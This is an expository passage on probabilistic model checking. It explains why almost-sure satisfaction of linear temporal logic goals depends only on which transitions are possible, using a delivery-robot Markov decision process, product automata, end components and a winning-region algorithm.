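# Almost-Sure Temporal-Logic Satisfaction When Candidate Models Differ Only in Probabilities

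## Models, temporal-logic goals and probability one

A Markov decision process is a mathematical model in which an agent picks an action in each state, and the state and action together determine the probability of each possible next state. According to *Model Checking Linear-Time Properties of Probabilistic Systems* (Baier, Größer and Ciesinski, 2009), Bellman and Howard began studying these models in the 1950s for optimisation problems in operations research. Researchers have since used them in robotics, control theory, reinforcement learning and the verification of randomised protocols.

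Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for goals that stretch over time, such as "keep coming back to the loading dock and never fall into the pit". Given a Markov decision process and an LTL goal, we can ask how likely the agent is to meet the goal if it acts optimally, and in particular whether it can do so with probability one.

The answer depends on the model, and people who build models seldom know the exact probabilities. They estimate them from data or experience, and may end up with several candidate models. Often these candidates differ only in how likely each transition is. Sometimes they also differ in which transitions are possible, which is a much more serious difference.

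### Chains, decisions and a delivery robot

The simplest model is a Markov chain, which has no choices. It consists of a set of states and, for each state, a probability distribution over the next state that depends only on the current state. A run is an infinite sequence of states in which every step has positive probability. The probability that a run begins with a particular finite sequence is the product of the transition probabilities along that sequence. These products determine the probability of every property that an LTL formula can express.

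A Markov decision process (MDP) has a finite set S of states, a finite set A of actions, and, for each state s and each action a available in s, a distribution δ(s, a) over next states. It also has a labelling function L, which assigns to each state the basic facts that are true in it. Reinforcement-learning texts usually add a reward function and a discount factor, which are not needed here. A Markov chain is an MDP in which every state has only one available action.

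Take a delivery robot with four places to be. Only in the Corridor does it have a real choice.

| State | Action | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Depot | go | Corridor, for certain |
| Corridor | push | Dock with probability p, otherwise still in Corridor |
| Corridor | rush | Dock with probability 1−ε, Pit with probability ε |
| Dock | return | Depot, for certain |
| Pit | wait | Pit, for ever |

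Pushing is slow but harmless. Rushing nearly always works, but if it fails, the robot ends up in the Pit, which is an absorbing state, meaning that no action leads out of it.

A policy is a rule that picks the next action, possibly at random, based on what has happened so far. "Always push" is a memoryless policy because it looks only at the current state. A policy has finite memory if a finite automaton can carry it out. For example, "push on odd-numbered laps and rush on even-numbered ones" needs one bit of memory. "Rush only on laps whose number is a perfect square" does not have finite memory, because the robot would have to count laps without limit.

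Once the robot's policy is fixed, no choices remain and the MDP becomes a Markov chain. If the policy has finite memory, each state of this chain pairs the robot's location with the contents of its memory. Raskin and Sankur (2014), in *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes*, compute each transition probability as a product of three factors: the probability that the policy picks the action, the probability that the action leads to the new state, and the probability that the memory changes in the required way. Only the second factor depends on the model, so the other two stay the same when one candidate model is swapped for another.

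The support of δ(s, a) is the set of next states that have positive probability:

Supp(δ(s, a)) = { t : δ(s, a)(t) > 0 }.

Chatterjee, de Alfaro and colleagues also call these states the possible destinations in *Qualitative Logics and Equivalences for Probabilistic Systems* (2009). Two MDPs are same-support models if they have the same states, actions and labels, and if every action in every state has the same support in both. Their positive probabilities may differ by any amount. Other things equal, robots with p = 0.9 and p = 0.001 are same-support models, and so are robots with ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.000001. Robots with ε = 0.000001 and ε = 0 are not, even though these values are much closer together, because Pit is not in the support of "rush" when ε = 0. The support of "push" also changes at p = 1, where a push always moves the robot from the Corridor to Dock, so Dock is the only state in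 the support.

### Goals in linear temporal logic

An LTL formula describes infinite runs. The smallest formulas are the labels themselves, such as Dock, which holds at a step if the robot is in the Dock at that step. From these one builds larger formulas with "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and two temporal operators:

- X φ ("next") holds at step i if φ holds at step i+1.
- φ U ψ ("until") holds at step i if ψ holds at some step j ≥ i, and φ holds at every step from i up to but not including j.

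A run satisfies a formula if the formula holds at its first step. Two abbreviations do most of the work in practice. F φ ("eventually") is short for true U φ, and G φ ("always") is short for ¬F¬φ: there is no step at which φ fails. Four patterns come up constantly:

- Safety, G ¬Pit: the robot is never in the Pit.
- Reachability, F Dock: the robot gets to the Dock at least once.
- Recurrence, GF Dock: at every step a visit to the Dock still lies ahead, so the robot visits the Dock infinitely often.
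- Persistence, FG Corridor: from some step on, the robot is in the Corridor and stays there.

Standard control problems fit these patterns. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) write balancing a pole on a cart as G up, driving an underpowered car up a hill as F goal, and swinging a pendulum upright and holding it there as FG up. Recurrence (GF) and persistence (FG) are easy to confuse because their formulas differ only in the order of two letters. A robot that shuttles forever between Depot and Dock satisfies GF Dock but not FG Dock, because it keeps leaving. The verification literature calls recurrence a "Büchi objective" and persistence a "co-Büchi objective", as in *A PSPACE Algorithm for Almost-Sure Rabin Objectives in Multi-Environment MDPs* (2024).

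No finite part of a run can determine whether a recurrence goal such as GF Dock holds. The goal could still fail after a million deliveries or hold after a million failed pushes. By contrast, a single fall into the Pit violates G ¬Pit, and a single arrival at the Dock satisfies F Dock.

The robot's goal is GF Dock ∧ G ¬Pit, which means it must keep making deliveries forever and never fall into the Pit. The second condition is redundant, since a robot in the Pit makes no more deliveries and so violates GF Dock, but including it makes explicit how the robot can fail.

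Much of the theory covers omega-regular objectives, which are the properties of infinite runs that a finite automaton can check. They include every LTL property and form a slightly larger class. Algorithms usually work with a standard form called the parity objective, in which every state has a number and a run succeeds if the largest number that occurs infinitely often is even. In the robot example, Dock has the number 2 and every other state has the number 1, so the largest number that occurs infinitely often is 2 exactly when the robot keeps returning to Dock. (Raskin and Sankur, among others, use the smallest number instead, and renumbering the states converts between the two conventions.) A more complicated formula may need a larger state space that records an automaton's progress as well as the robot's position.

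None of these formulas contains p or ε. This is a large part of why people in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to act by trial and error, use LTL to specify goals. The usual alternative is a reward function, which gives the agent points for being in certain states, and good point values can depend on the probabilities. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example. An agent must reach a goal without ever touching a bad state. Its first action leads through a bad state for one step and then to the goal. Its second action leads safely to the goal with probability 1−q, but with probability q the agent enters a bad state and stays there for ever. The second action is the right one whenever q < 1, since the first always touches a bad state.

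Now try to get this behaviour out of rewards. Let the goal be worth 1 and each step in a bad state cost r, and discount each further step of delay by a factor of 0.8. Being stuck for ever costs r(1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + …) = 5r. The first action is therefore worth 0.8 − r, and the second 0.8(1−q) − 5qr. The second comes out ahead when

r(1 − 5q) > 0.8q.

With q = 0.1, any penalty above 0.16 works. With q = 0.3, the left side is negative for every positive r, so no penalty works. The threshold is q = 0.2. The LTL goal is ¬bad U goal for every value of q, and the second action maximises the probability of satisfying it for every q below one.

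*Jaxolotl* (Jackermeier, Cloete and Abate, 2026) compares six methods for training a single agent to carry out whatever LTL instruction it receives. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Hau and Abate, 2026) covers the case where the agent does not know the transition probabilities. The agent holds a belief about them and updates it after each step, while the formula stays fixed.

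But the chance of achieving a goal can depend on the probabilities even when they don't appear in the goal. In the slip example, the agent's maximum probability of success is 1−q.

### Sure, almost sure and limit sure

If we toss a fair coin until it lands heads, heads comes up with probability one, but not on every possible run. The coin could land tails forever. For every n, that run must begin with n tails, so its probability is at most (1/2)ⁿ and must therefore be zero.

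A policy satisfies a goal surely if every run that can occur under it satisfies the goal, and almost surely if the runs that satisfy the goal have probability one. When a fair coin is tossed forever, "eventually heads" holds almost surely but not surely. Baier and colleagues give a similar example, in which a protocol resends a message over a faulty channel until it gets through, and each attempt succeeds with probability 0.9. The message gets through within three attempts with probability 0.999 and eventually with probability one, although a run in which every attempt fails is possible.

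The robot that always pushes never touches the Pit, so it satisfies G ¬Pit surely. It satisfies GF Dock only almost surely, because there are runs in which every push fails from some point on, but they have probability zero.

Chatterjee, de Alfaro and colleagues give two reasons for requiring probability exactly one rather than a high threshold such as 0.99. First, anyone who sets such a threshold has to justify it by analysing how much failure the whole system can tolerate, which is generally hard. Second, answers about probability zero or one are more robust to errors in the transition probabilities than numerical answers are. The second reason is the one that matters here, but as the example of ε suggests, it applies only if the errors don't turn a zero probability into a positive one or the reverse.

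Under a third, weaker notion, a goal is achievable limit-surely if, for every positive error, some policy fails with at most that probability. The policy may depend on the error, and there may be no single policy that succeeds with probability one. De Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman illustrate this gap in *Concurrent Reachability Games* with a snowball fight. One player is hiding behind a small hill and wants to get home, and the other has a single snowball. In each round, the first player chooses whether to run and the second simultaneously chooses whether to throw. A throw hits the first player if they are running, but if they are hiding, it uses up the snowball and they can then get home safely.

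Suppose the hidden player runs with probability r in each round. If the opponent throws at some point, the throw hits a running player with probability at most r. If the opponent never throws, the player gets home almost surely, by the argument about the coin. So the chance of failure is at most r, and the player can make r as small as desired. But r cannot be zero, because the player would then stay behind the hill forever if the opponent never threw. The player can therefore get home limit-surely but not almost surely.

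Almost-sure and limit-sure satisfaction can differ only when something acts like an opponent. In a single finite MDP with an LTL goal, they coincide because some policy always attains the highest possible probability of satisfying the goal. So if the robot can get its failure probability below every positive bound, it can also get it to zero.

The gap between winning almost surely and winning with probability arbitrarily close to one can reappear when the agent faces several candidate models and does not know which is true. Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with two card games in *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective*. In the first, one card is missing from a deck of 52. The player may look at the top card and reshuffle as often as desired, and must finally name the missing card. The player wins almost surely by looking until 51 different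 cards have turned up and then naming the remaining one. In the second game, the deck has 53 cards, including one duplicate that the player must name. The best plan is to sample for a long time and name the most frequent card. This wins with probability as close to one as the player likes, but never equal to one, because a different card can always turn up most often by chance.

The models in the second game differ in more than their probabilities. Every deck can show every card, but naming the seven of clubs leads to a win in one model and to a loss in all the others, so where that action can lead depends on the model.

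### When do the candidate models agree?

Suppose the robot's designers have several candidate models, each with its own p and ε. One engineer has timed the door at the end of the Corridor and puts p at 0.7, while another thinks the door sticks and puts p at 0.05. Their estimates of ε differ by a factor of a thousand. When do such models agree on what the robot can guarantee, and when does a single policy achieve that guarantee in all of them?

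If two finite MDPs are same-support models, then for every LTL goal, exactly the same states in both models have a policy that satisfies the goal with probability one. A single finite-memory policy satisfies the goal with probability one from all of those states in both models.

In *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification* (1995), Courcoubetis and Yannakakis already called it well known that "the exact values of the probabilities are not important" for verifying Markov chains. Raskin and Sankur recall the corresponding fact for MDPs with parity objectives. The two engineers therefore need not settle their argument about the robot, provided both hold that p and ε lie strictly between zero and one. "Always push" meets the goal almost surely in either model. However, a delivery takes 1/p pushes on average, which is fewer than two in the first engineer's model and twenty in the second's.

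A third engineer insists that rushing is perfectly safe, so ε = 0. This engineer's model has a different support, and in it "always rush" also meets the goal. For any positive ε, "always rush" almost surely ends in the Pit.

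## Why only the possible transitions matter in a Markov chain

Same-support models are easiest to compare when the robot's policy is fixed, which reduces each model to a finite Markov chain. If two such chains are same-support models, an LTL formula has probability one in the first exactly when it has probability one in the second, and likewise for probability zero.

The proof uses the graph of the chain, which has a vertex for each state and an edge from s to t whenever the chain can move from s to t in one step. Two chains with the same supports therefore have the same graph. We have to show that the graph and the labels determine whether a formula has probability one.

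### Running an automaton alongside the chain

Whether a run satisfies a formula usually depends on the order in which it visits states, which the chain's current state does not record. A deterministic parity automaton can record it. The automaton has finitely many states and reads the run's labels one at a time, and its current state and the next label determine its next state. Each automaton state has a number, and the automaton accepts the run if the numbers of the states it visits meet the parity objective. For every LTL formula, there is a deterministic parity automaton that accepts exactly the runs satisfying the formula, but its size can be doubly exponential in the formula's length, as Kini and Viswanathan (2017) recall in *Complexity of Model Checking MDPs against LTL Specifications*.

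Now let the automaton read the labels while the chain runs. The pair (s, m), where s is the chain's state and m is the automaton's state, moves at random, and these pairs form a new Markov chain called the product. Write P(s, t) for the probability that the chain moves from s to t, and γ(m, L(t)) for the automaton's next state after it reads the label of t. The product moves from (s, m) to (t, m′) with probability

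P(s, t) if m′ = γ(m, L(t)), and 0 otherwise.

The rule γ contains no probabilities, so the product has an edge from (s, m) to (t, m′) exactly when the chain has an edge from s to t and γ gives m′. If two chains have the same supports and labels, their products therefore have the same graph. The automaton must be deterministic, because otherwise its next state would require a choice and the product would no longer be a Markov chain.

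For GF Dock, an automaton with two states is enough. It is in the state "delivered", with number 2, if the label it has just read is Dock, and in the state "waiting", with number 1, after any other label. If the robot always pushes, the product looks like this:

| Product state | Number | Next product state |
|---|---|---|
| Depot, waiting | 1 | Corridor, waiting |
| Corridor, waiting | 1 | Dock, delivered (probability p) or Corridor, waiting (probability 1−p) |
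| Dock, delivered | 2 | Depot, waiting |
| Pit, waiting | 1 | Pit, waiting |

In this case the robot's location determines the automaton's state, so the product is no larger than the chain. Other goals need a larger product. The formula GF (Corridor ∧ X Corridor) holds if the robot infinitely often spends two consecutive steps in the Corridor. For a robot that always pushes, this means that infinitely many pushes fail. An automaton for this formula has to record whether the robot was in the Corridor one step ago. The product then has two Corridor states, "just arrived" with number 1 and "still there" with number 2. From either state, a failed push leads to "still there" and a successful push leads to the Dock.

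### Where a run ends up

Two states belong to the same strongly connected component of a graph if each can reach the other. A component is a bottom strongly connected component, or bottom component, if no edge leaves it. In the table above, Depot, Corridor and Dock form one bottom component, and Pit forms another. If the robot always rushes instead, an edge leads from Corridor to Pit. Depot, Corridor and Dock still form a component, but a run can now leave it, so Pit is the only bottom component.

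Every state has a path to a bottom component. We can build such a path by moving to a new component as long as the current one has an exit. We can never return to a component we have left, because the two components would then be one. There are only finitely many components, so we eventually reach one without an exit.

Let n be the number of states in the product, and let q be its smallest positive transition probability. The shortest path from a state to a bottom component never visits a state twice, so it has fewer than n steps. Each step has probability at least q, so the run follows this path with probability at least qⁿ. The run cannot leave a bottom component, so from any state it will be in one n steps later with probability at least qⁿ.

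Now cut the run into blocks of n steps. The probability that it is still outside every bottom component after the first block is at most 1−qⁿ. The future of a Markov chain depends only on its current state, so the same estimate applies to the second block whatever happened in the first, and so on. This gives

Pr(still outside every bottom component after k blocks) ≤ (1 − qⁿ)ᵏ.

Since qⁿ is positive, the right-hand side tends to zero as k grows. A run that never enters a bottom component is still outside after k blocks for every k, so the probability of never entering one is zero.

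This bound is very crude. Take the robot that always rushes, with ε = 0.1. It is still out of the Pit after k laps with probability 0.9ᵏ, which drops below one half on the seventh lap, or after 21 steps. The product has four states and q = 0.1, so the bound is 0.9999ᵏ, and it takes 6,932 blocks of four steps to drop below one half. But the argument only requires the bound to get to zero in the end, and for that q merely has to be positive. It always is in a finite chain, because the smallest of finitely many positive numbers is positive. (An infinite chain may have no smallest positive probability, and then the argument can fail.)

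The same reasoning applies inside a bottom component C. For any state t in C, every state of C has a path to t of at most n steps, so the probability that the run goes k blocks without visiting t is at most (1−qⁿ)ᵏ. Hence, after any given step, the probability that the run never visits t again is zero. If the run visits t only finitely often, there is some step after which it never visits t again. There are only countably many steps, so the probability that this happens for any of them is also zero. The run therefore visits t infinitely often with probability one. Since C is finite, the run visits all its states infinitely often with probability one.

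The same argument works if we replace t with a particular transition or finite sequence of transitions inside C, so the run almost surely goes through each of these infinitely often as well.

Therefore, with probability one, the states that a run visits infinitely often are exactly the states of one bottom component. *A Direct Reduction from Stochastic Parity Games to Simple Stochastic Games* (2025) states the theorem in this form. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis call it "a fundamental property of Markov chains" and refer to a textbook for the proof.

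### When the probability is one

Almost every run that enters a bottom component C of the product meets all the numbers in C infinitely often, and meets no other number infinitely often. So the automaton accepts almost all of these runs if the largest number in C is even, and almost none of them if it is odd. Call C accepting in the first case and rejecting in the second. (*Online Monitoring ω-Regular Properties in Unknown Markov Chains* (2020) uses the words "good" and "bad".) The probability of a formula φ is then

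Pr(φ) = the sum of Pr(the run enters C) over all accepting bottom components C.

Every bottom component that the start state can reach has a positive probability of being the one the run enters, because a finite path leads there. These probabilities add up to one. Two facts follow:

- Pr(φ) = 1 exactly when every reachable bottom component is accepting.
- Pr(φ) > 0 exactly when at least one reachable bottom component is accepting.

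We can check both conditions on the graph without knowing any probabilities. Two chains with the same supports and labels have the same product graph, with the same numbers on its states. Each condition therefore holds for both chains or for neither, which proves the claim for Markov chains.

For a recurrence goal such as GF Dock, a bottom component is accepting if it contains the Dock. So GF Dock has probability one exactly when the robot can reach the Dock from every reachable state.

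Under "always push", the robot can reach only one bottom component, the delivery loop, and the largest number there is 2. GF Dock therefore has probability one both for p = 0.5 and for p = 0.001, although the two robots deliver at very different rates. With p = 0.5, a lap takes four steps on average, and the chance that a visit to the Corridor begins with ten failed pushes is below one in a thousand. With p = 0.001, a lap takes 1,002 steps on average, and the chance of an initial streak of failures drops below one in a thousand only when the streak reaches 6,905. Both robots still keep delivering forever, which is all that GF Dock requires.

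The product for the formula about failing pushes is also a single component when the robot starts at the Depot, and that component contains the state "still there" with number 2. So with probability one, infinitely many pushes fail, even if p = 0.999999. This changes only at p = 1, when the edge for a failed push disappears from the graph.

The numbers do matter when the run can reach both an accepting and a rejecting bottom component. The probability of the formula is then strictly between zero and one in every same-support chain, but the graph does not determine its value. Suppose that on the first lap the robot tosses a fair coin before every attempt to leave the Corridor, and pushes or rushes depending on the result. On later laps it always pushes. Its probability x of meeting GF Dock is the probability that it gets out of the Corridor safely the first time. Since a failed push leaves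 the robot where it was,

x = ½(p + (1−p)x) + ½(1−ε), which gives x = 1 − ε/(1+p).

With ε = 0.1, this is about 0.933 for p = 0.5 and about 0.900 for p = 0.001. If p and ε are strictly between zero and one, x is never zero or one.

Larger chains need one such linear equation for each state whose probability is not yet known. Programs usually search the graph first for states where the answer is zero or one, which, as Chatterjee and colleagues point out, leaves fewer states for the numerical calculation. A program that only checks whether the probability is one doesn't need the transition probabilities. The algorithms in *Symbolic Algorithms for Qualitative Analysis of Markov Decision Processes with Büchi Objectives* (2011) store an MDP as an ordinary graph, with one extra bit per state to show whether the agent or chance picks the next state.

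### A proof without an automaton

Courcoubetis and Yannakakis instead prove the result for chains by changing the chain and simplifying the formula step by step, until no temporal operators are left.

The procedure begins with an innermost subformula φ U ψ, where φ and ψ contain no temporal operators. A search of the graph sorts the states into those from which φ U ψ holds with probability one, those from which it holds with probability zero, and those in between. The procedure then splits each in-between state into two copies, one for the runs on which φ U ψ will hold and one for the runs on which it will fail. In the new chain, φ U ψ is almost surely equivalent to a label on the current state, so the label can replace it in the formula. The procedure handles "next" similarly. Once these steps have removed every temporal operator, the formula concerns only the first state of the run, and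 its probability is one exactly when every possible first state satisfies it.

A robot that starts at the Depot and always rushes satisfies F Dock (that is, true U Dock) with probability 1−ε. The probability is also 1−ε from the Corridor, but it is one from the Dock and zero from the Pit. The new chain therefore has two copies each of the Depot and the Corridor. One copy of the Corridor leads only to the Dock, and the other leads only to the Pit. The chain starts in the successful copy of the Depot with probability 1−ε and in the unsuccessful copy with probability ε. F Dock does not have probability one because the unsuccessful copy is a possible first state. Changing ε changes how likely each copy is, but both copies exist for every ε strictly between zero and one.

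Each operator at most doubles the size of the graph, so the yes-or-no test takes time exponential in the length of the formula but linear in the number of states and edges in the chain. Finding the exact probability takes time polynomial in the size of the chain, which here includes the digits needed to write the transition probabilities as well as the states and edges, unless we assume exact arithmetic on real numbers.

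### From terminating programs to temporal logic

The result grew out of work on programs that make random choices. *Termination of Probabilistic Concurrent Programs* (Hart, Sharir and Pnueli, 1983) studies several processes that run side by side and may use randomness. A scheduler chooses which process moves next, in any way that is fair to all of them. For finite state spaces, the paper gives necessary and sufficient conditions for the processes to reach a set of goal states with probability one under every such scheduler. A computer can check these conditions, which depend only on "the topology of the transitions", not on their probabilities.

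*Automatic Verification of Probabilistic Concurrent Finite-State Programs* (Vardi, 1985) covers all of LTL, not just the goal of reaching a set of states. Its general algorithm used doubly exponential space. The paper also described a shortcut, but Vardi later found an error in the shortcut. For Markov chains, Courcoubetis and Yannakakis reduced the space needed for the probability-one test to polynomial, the same as for checking that every run of a system without probabilities satisfies an LTL formula. They also showed that when a scheduler makes some of the choices, the test can be done in doubly exponential time, and no algorithm can do better in the worst case.

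McIver and Morgan (2002), in *Almost-certain eventualities and abstract probabilities in the quantitative temporal logic qTL*, credit Vardi with showing that almost-sure LTL properties depend only on abstract probabilities. An abstract probability is known only to stay some fixed margin away from zero and one, so it can vary. For example, the door at the end of the Corridor might stick more on damp days, so that p varies between 0.2 and 0.7. The argument with blocks still works because every possible step has probability at least q.

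McIver and Morgan show that replacing random steps with choices that somebody makes requires care, even if the probability values don't matter. Their example has states 0, 1 and 2. From 1 or 2, the system jumps at random to any of the three states, and once it is in 0 it stays there. Starting from 1, it reaches 0 with probability one, but it reaches 2 with probability less than one because it may land in 0 first. If a helper picked the jumps, the system could certainly reach 2, which is too optimistic, while an adversary could keep it from ever reaching 0, which is too pessimistic.

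The correct condition combines the helper and the adversary. In a finite system, a run reaches a target set with probability one exactly when the target stays reachable until the run gets there, whatever the random steps do. "Reachable" corresponds to the helper and "whatever the random steps do" to the adversary. In the example, state 0 is always reachable, but state 2 becomes unreachable after a jump to state 0.

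### Fairness instead of probability

Aminof, Ball and Kupferman arrive at the same condition in *Reasoning about Systems with Transition Fairness*, using a model without probabilities. Their systems are plain graphs, and they consider only fair runs. A run is fair if, whenever it visits a state infinitely often, it also takes every transition out of that state infinitely often. A run of the robot in which every push fails from some point on is not fair, because it visits the Corridor infinitely often but takes the transition to the Dock only finitely often.

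In a finite graph, every fair run ends up in a bottom component and visits every state in it infinitely often. Because the graph is finite, the run must visit some state infinitely often. By fairness, it also visits that state's successors infinitely often, then their successors, and so on. The set of states it visits infinitely often therefore has no exit, and the run can get from any of these states to any other, so the set is a bottom component. Aminof and colleagues also show that every finite path is the beginning of some fair run.

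These two facts imply that every fair run reaches a target if and only if the target stays reachable on every run, fair or not, until the run reaches it. This is McIver and Morgan's condition. So for reaching a set of states in a finite chain, "with probability one" and "on every fair run" mean the same thing. *Progress, Justness and Fairness* (2018) confirms a related claim by Pnueli, that his notion of extreme fairness coincides with a probabilistic notion of fairness for finite-state programs. Extreme fairness extends the fairness requirement from single transitions to any task that a suitable language can describe.

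For more complicated formulas, fairness in the original chain is too weak. Suppose the robot always pushes. In one possible run, the first push works on every odd-numbered lap, while on every even-numbered lap the first push fails and the second works. This run is fair because it takes both transitions out of the Corridor infinitely often. But it never has two failed pushes in a row, although for any p strictly between zero and one, two failures in a row occur infinitely often with probability one.

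We can fix this by requiring fairness in the product. There the automaton counts consecutive failures, so the run is unfair because it visits the state "Corridor after one failure" infinitely often without ever taking the transition to "Corridor after two failures". Aminof and colleagues prove that this mismatch is a general obstacle, because an automaton may accept a fair run of the original system even though the product has no fair accepting run. A formula has probability one exactly when the automaton accepts every fair run of the product, because fair runs can end up in any reachable bottom component and nowhere else.

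People who have no probabilities can therefore also model the door by saying that a push may work or fail, and assuming fairness. But for the robot with a constant p, assuming that the door will not stay stuck forever still amounts to assuming that p is greater than zero.

### Large sets of runs

Topology provides another sense in which nearly all runs can satisfy a formula. In *Temporal logics and model checking for fairly correct systems*, Varacca and Völzer (2006) call a system fairly correct if it satisfies its specification under some fairness assumption. They show that a system is fairly correct exactly when the set of runs that satisfy its specification is co-meager, meaning large in the topological sense.

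We can describe co-meager sets with a game in which two players, the spoiler and the builder, construct a run together. The spoiler chooses a finite path of any length from the start state, then the builder and the spoiler take turns extending it by finite paths forever. The builder wins if the infinite run satisfies the specification. The set of satisfying runs is co-meager exactly when the builder has a winning strategy.

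Suppose the robot always pushes and the specification is GF Dock. The spoiler may add a million failed pushes on each turn, but the builder can always add a successful one afterward, so the robot visits the Dock infinitely often. If the robot always rushes, the spoiler steers it into the Pit on the first turn and wins.

Varacca and Völzer prove that for omega-regular specifications of finite-state systems, a set of runs is large in this sense exactly when it has probability one. For Markov chains, the game shows why. If the product has a reachable rejecting bottom component, the spoiler moves there at once and visits the component's largest number on every turn. That number is odd, and no larger one can appear again, so the builder loses. If every reachable bottom component is accepting, the builder moves into one and wins by visiting its largest number on every turn. So the builder can win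 exactly when the formula has probability one, and both players' strategies depend only on which transitions are possible.

The two notions of size can disagree on properties that a finite automaton cannot check. One such property is that, in the long run, half of all pushes succeed. If the robot always pushes, this has probability one when p = 0.5, by the law of large numbers, and probability zero when p = 0.001. But the set of runs with this property is not co-meager for any p, because the spoiler can add enough failed pushes on every turn to bring the share of successes below one tenth. An automaton would have to count pushes without limit to check this property, so no LTL formula can express it.

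## How one policy serves every model with the same possible transitions

In an MDP, unlike in a Markov chain, an agent chooses actions, and there are two claims to prove about same-support models. First, a finite-memory policy that satisfies a goal almost surely in one model does so in all of them. Second, the models have the same almost-sure winning region, the set of states from which some policy satisfies the goal with probability one.

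When two models have different supports, the robot may be able to win from the same places in both, but a policy that wins in one may fail in the other. For example, because the robot can always push, it can win GF Dock from the same places whether ε is 0.1 or 0, but "always rush" wins only when ε = 0.

### Carrying a policy from one model to another

The claim about policies follows from the result for chains. Under a finite-memory policy, each model becomes a finite Markov chain whose states pair a location with memory contents. The model affects this chain only through the probabilities that actions lead from one location to another. Same-support models agree on which of these probabilities are positive, so their chains have the same graph and labels. An LTL formula that has probability one in one chain therefore has probability one in the others.

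This holds whether a programmer wrote the policy by hand or a learning algorithm found it in a simulator with the wrong value of p. Failure also carries over between models. For example, a policy that rushes on every hundredth lap falls short of probability one for every ε strictly between zero and one. The argument needs finite memory because a policy that counts without limit can win almost surely in one model but not in another with the same possible transitions.

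Suppose the agent can win almost surely from some state in one model. If a finite-memory policy does this, the same policy wins almost surely from that state in every model with the same support, so the state belongs to all their winning regions. To prove that these models have the same winning region, we therefore only need to show that whenever any policy wins almost surely, a finite-memory policy does too.

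### End components

In a Markov chain, almost every run ends up in a bottom component. The counterpart in an MDP is an end component, which consists of a set of states and, for each of them, at least one action, such that

- none of these actions can lead out of the set, and
- the agent can get from any state in the set to any other using only these actions.

If p and ε lie strictly between zero and one, the robot's model has two end components. One contains the Depot, the Corridor and the Dock with the actions "go", "push" and "return". The other is the Pit with "wait". "Rush" belongs to neither, because it may lead to the Pit, which the robot cannot leave. The Corridor with "push" is not an end component by itself, because a push may succeed and move the robot out of the Corridor.

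If two end components share a state, their union is also an end component. Each state therefore belongs to at most one maximal end component, meaning one that no larger end component contains. If no state offers a choice, the end components are the bottom strongly connected components of a Markov chain. If every action has only one possible outcome, the maximal end components are the strongly connected components of an ordinary graph, except for single states without a self-loop.

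Under any policy, the states and actions that a run uses infinitely often form an end component with probability one. Suppose action a can lead from s to t with probability x > 0. The chance that the run takes a in s at least N more times and never moves to t is at most (1−x)ᴺ, which tends to zero as N grows. So if the run takes a in s infinitely often, it almost surely moves to t infinitely often. The same is true of every possible outcome of every action that the run keeps using, so none of these actions leads out of the set of states that it keeps visiting. Since the run keeps returning to all of these states, each of them can reach the others.

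Even if the policy randomises or remembers the whole past, the chance of moving to t after the agent takes a in s is still x. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore state the result for arbitrary policies in their paper on multiple environments.

### Inside an end component, the best probability is zero or one

Suppose the agent must stay in an end component D of the product of the MDP and a parity automaton. D is called winning if it contains an end component E, possibly D itself, whose largest priority is even.

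If D is winning, the agent can satisfy the parity objective with probability one. Let t be a state in E that has E's largest number. In every other state of E, the agent takes an action that starts a shortest path to t. It may end up elsewhere in E, but it still has a path to t from there, and the argument with blocks of steps shows that it almost surely returns to t infinitely often. In the states of D outside E, the agent takes an action that starts a shortest path to E. This policy is deterministic and depends only on the current product state.

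If D is not winning, the agent fails with probability one, because almost every run settles in an end component inside D, and the largest number in every such component is odd.

So the best probability is either one or zero, depending only on the supports and the numbers on the states. Raskin and Sankur state this as a lemma about two strongly connected MDPs with the same supports. Both models have the same best value, and a single policy attains it in both.

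Checking only the largest number in D is not enough, because D can contain a smaller end component whose largest number is even. Suppose the robot can also park at the Dock, which keeps it there for certain, and the goal is FG Dock. The Dock then has the number 2 and every other state has the number 3. The Depot, the Corridor and the Dock form an end component whose largest number is 3, which is odd, but the Dock with "park" is a smaller end component whose largest number is 2. The robot wins by pushing until it gets to the Dock and then parking there.

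Outside the end components, the best probability of success can be anything from zero to one. With probability one, a successful run settles in a winning end component, so no policy can succeed with a higher probability than the maximum probability of reaching such a component. The agent can attain this maximum by following a policy that maximizes the probability of reaching a winning end component, then switching to the policy described above once it arrives. A state is therefore in the almost-sure winning region exactly when the agent can reach a winning end component from it with probability one.

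### Computing the winning region

This gives a procedure for finding the winning region:

```
INPUT    supports and labels of the MDP; parity automaton for the goal

1. Build the product. Its states are pairs (s, m), and action a can
   lead from (s, m) to (t, γ(m, L(t))) for each t in Supp(δ(s, a)).

2. Find the maximal end components of the product.

3. Mark each maximal end component C for which WINS(C) is "yes".
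      WINS(C):
         k := largest number in C
         if k is even, return "yes"
         delete the states of C with number k,
            and all actions that may lead to them
         find the maximal end components of what is left
         return "yes" if WINS is "yes" for any of them, else "no"
   T := all states in marked components

4. Repeat until nothing changes:
      delete every state that has no path to T
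      delete every action that may lead to a deleted state

OUTPUT   the product states that are left
```

A state s of the MDP is winning if a run from s begins in one of the remaining product states. WINS can safely delete the states numbered k when the largest number k is odd, because any end component that contains one of them also has k as its largest number.

Steps 2 and 3 require finding maximal end components. *INTERLEAVE* (Bansal and Singh, 2025) presents a basic method that follows closely from the definition. The method first splits the graph into strongly connected components. If no action can lead out of a component, it is a maximal end component. Otherwise, the method deletes the actions that may lead out, discards states that have no actions left, and splits what remains again. *Symbolic Algorithms for Graphs and Markov Decision Processes with Fairness Objectives* (2018) proves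 the method correct using the invariant that every end component lies within a single candidate set. Splitting preserves this invariant because the states of an end component can all reach one another, and deleting actions preserves it because the deleted actions cannot belong to any end component.

In the robot example, suppose the goal is GF Dock and p and ε are strictly between zero and one. As before, the robot's location determines the automaton's state, so we can name the product states by location. The Dock has the number 2, and all other locations have the number 1.

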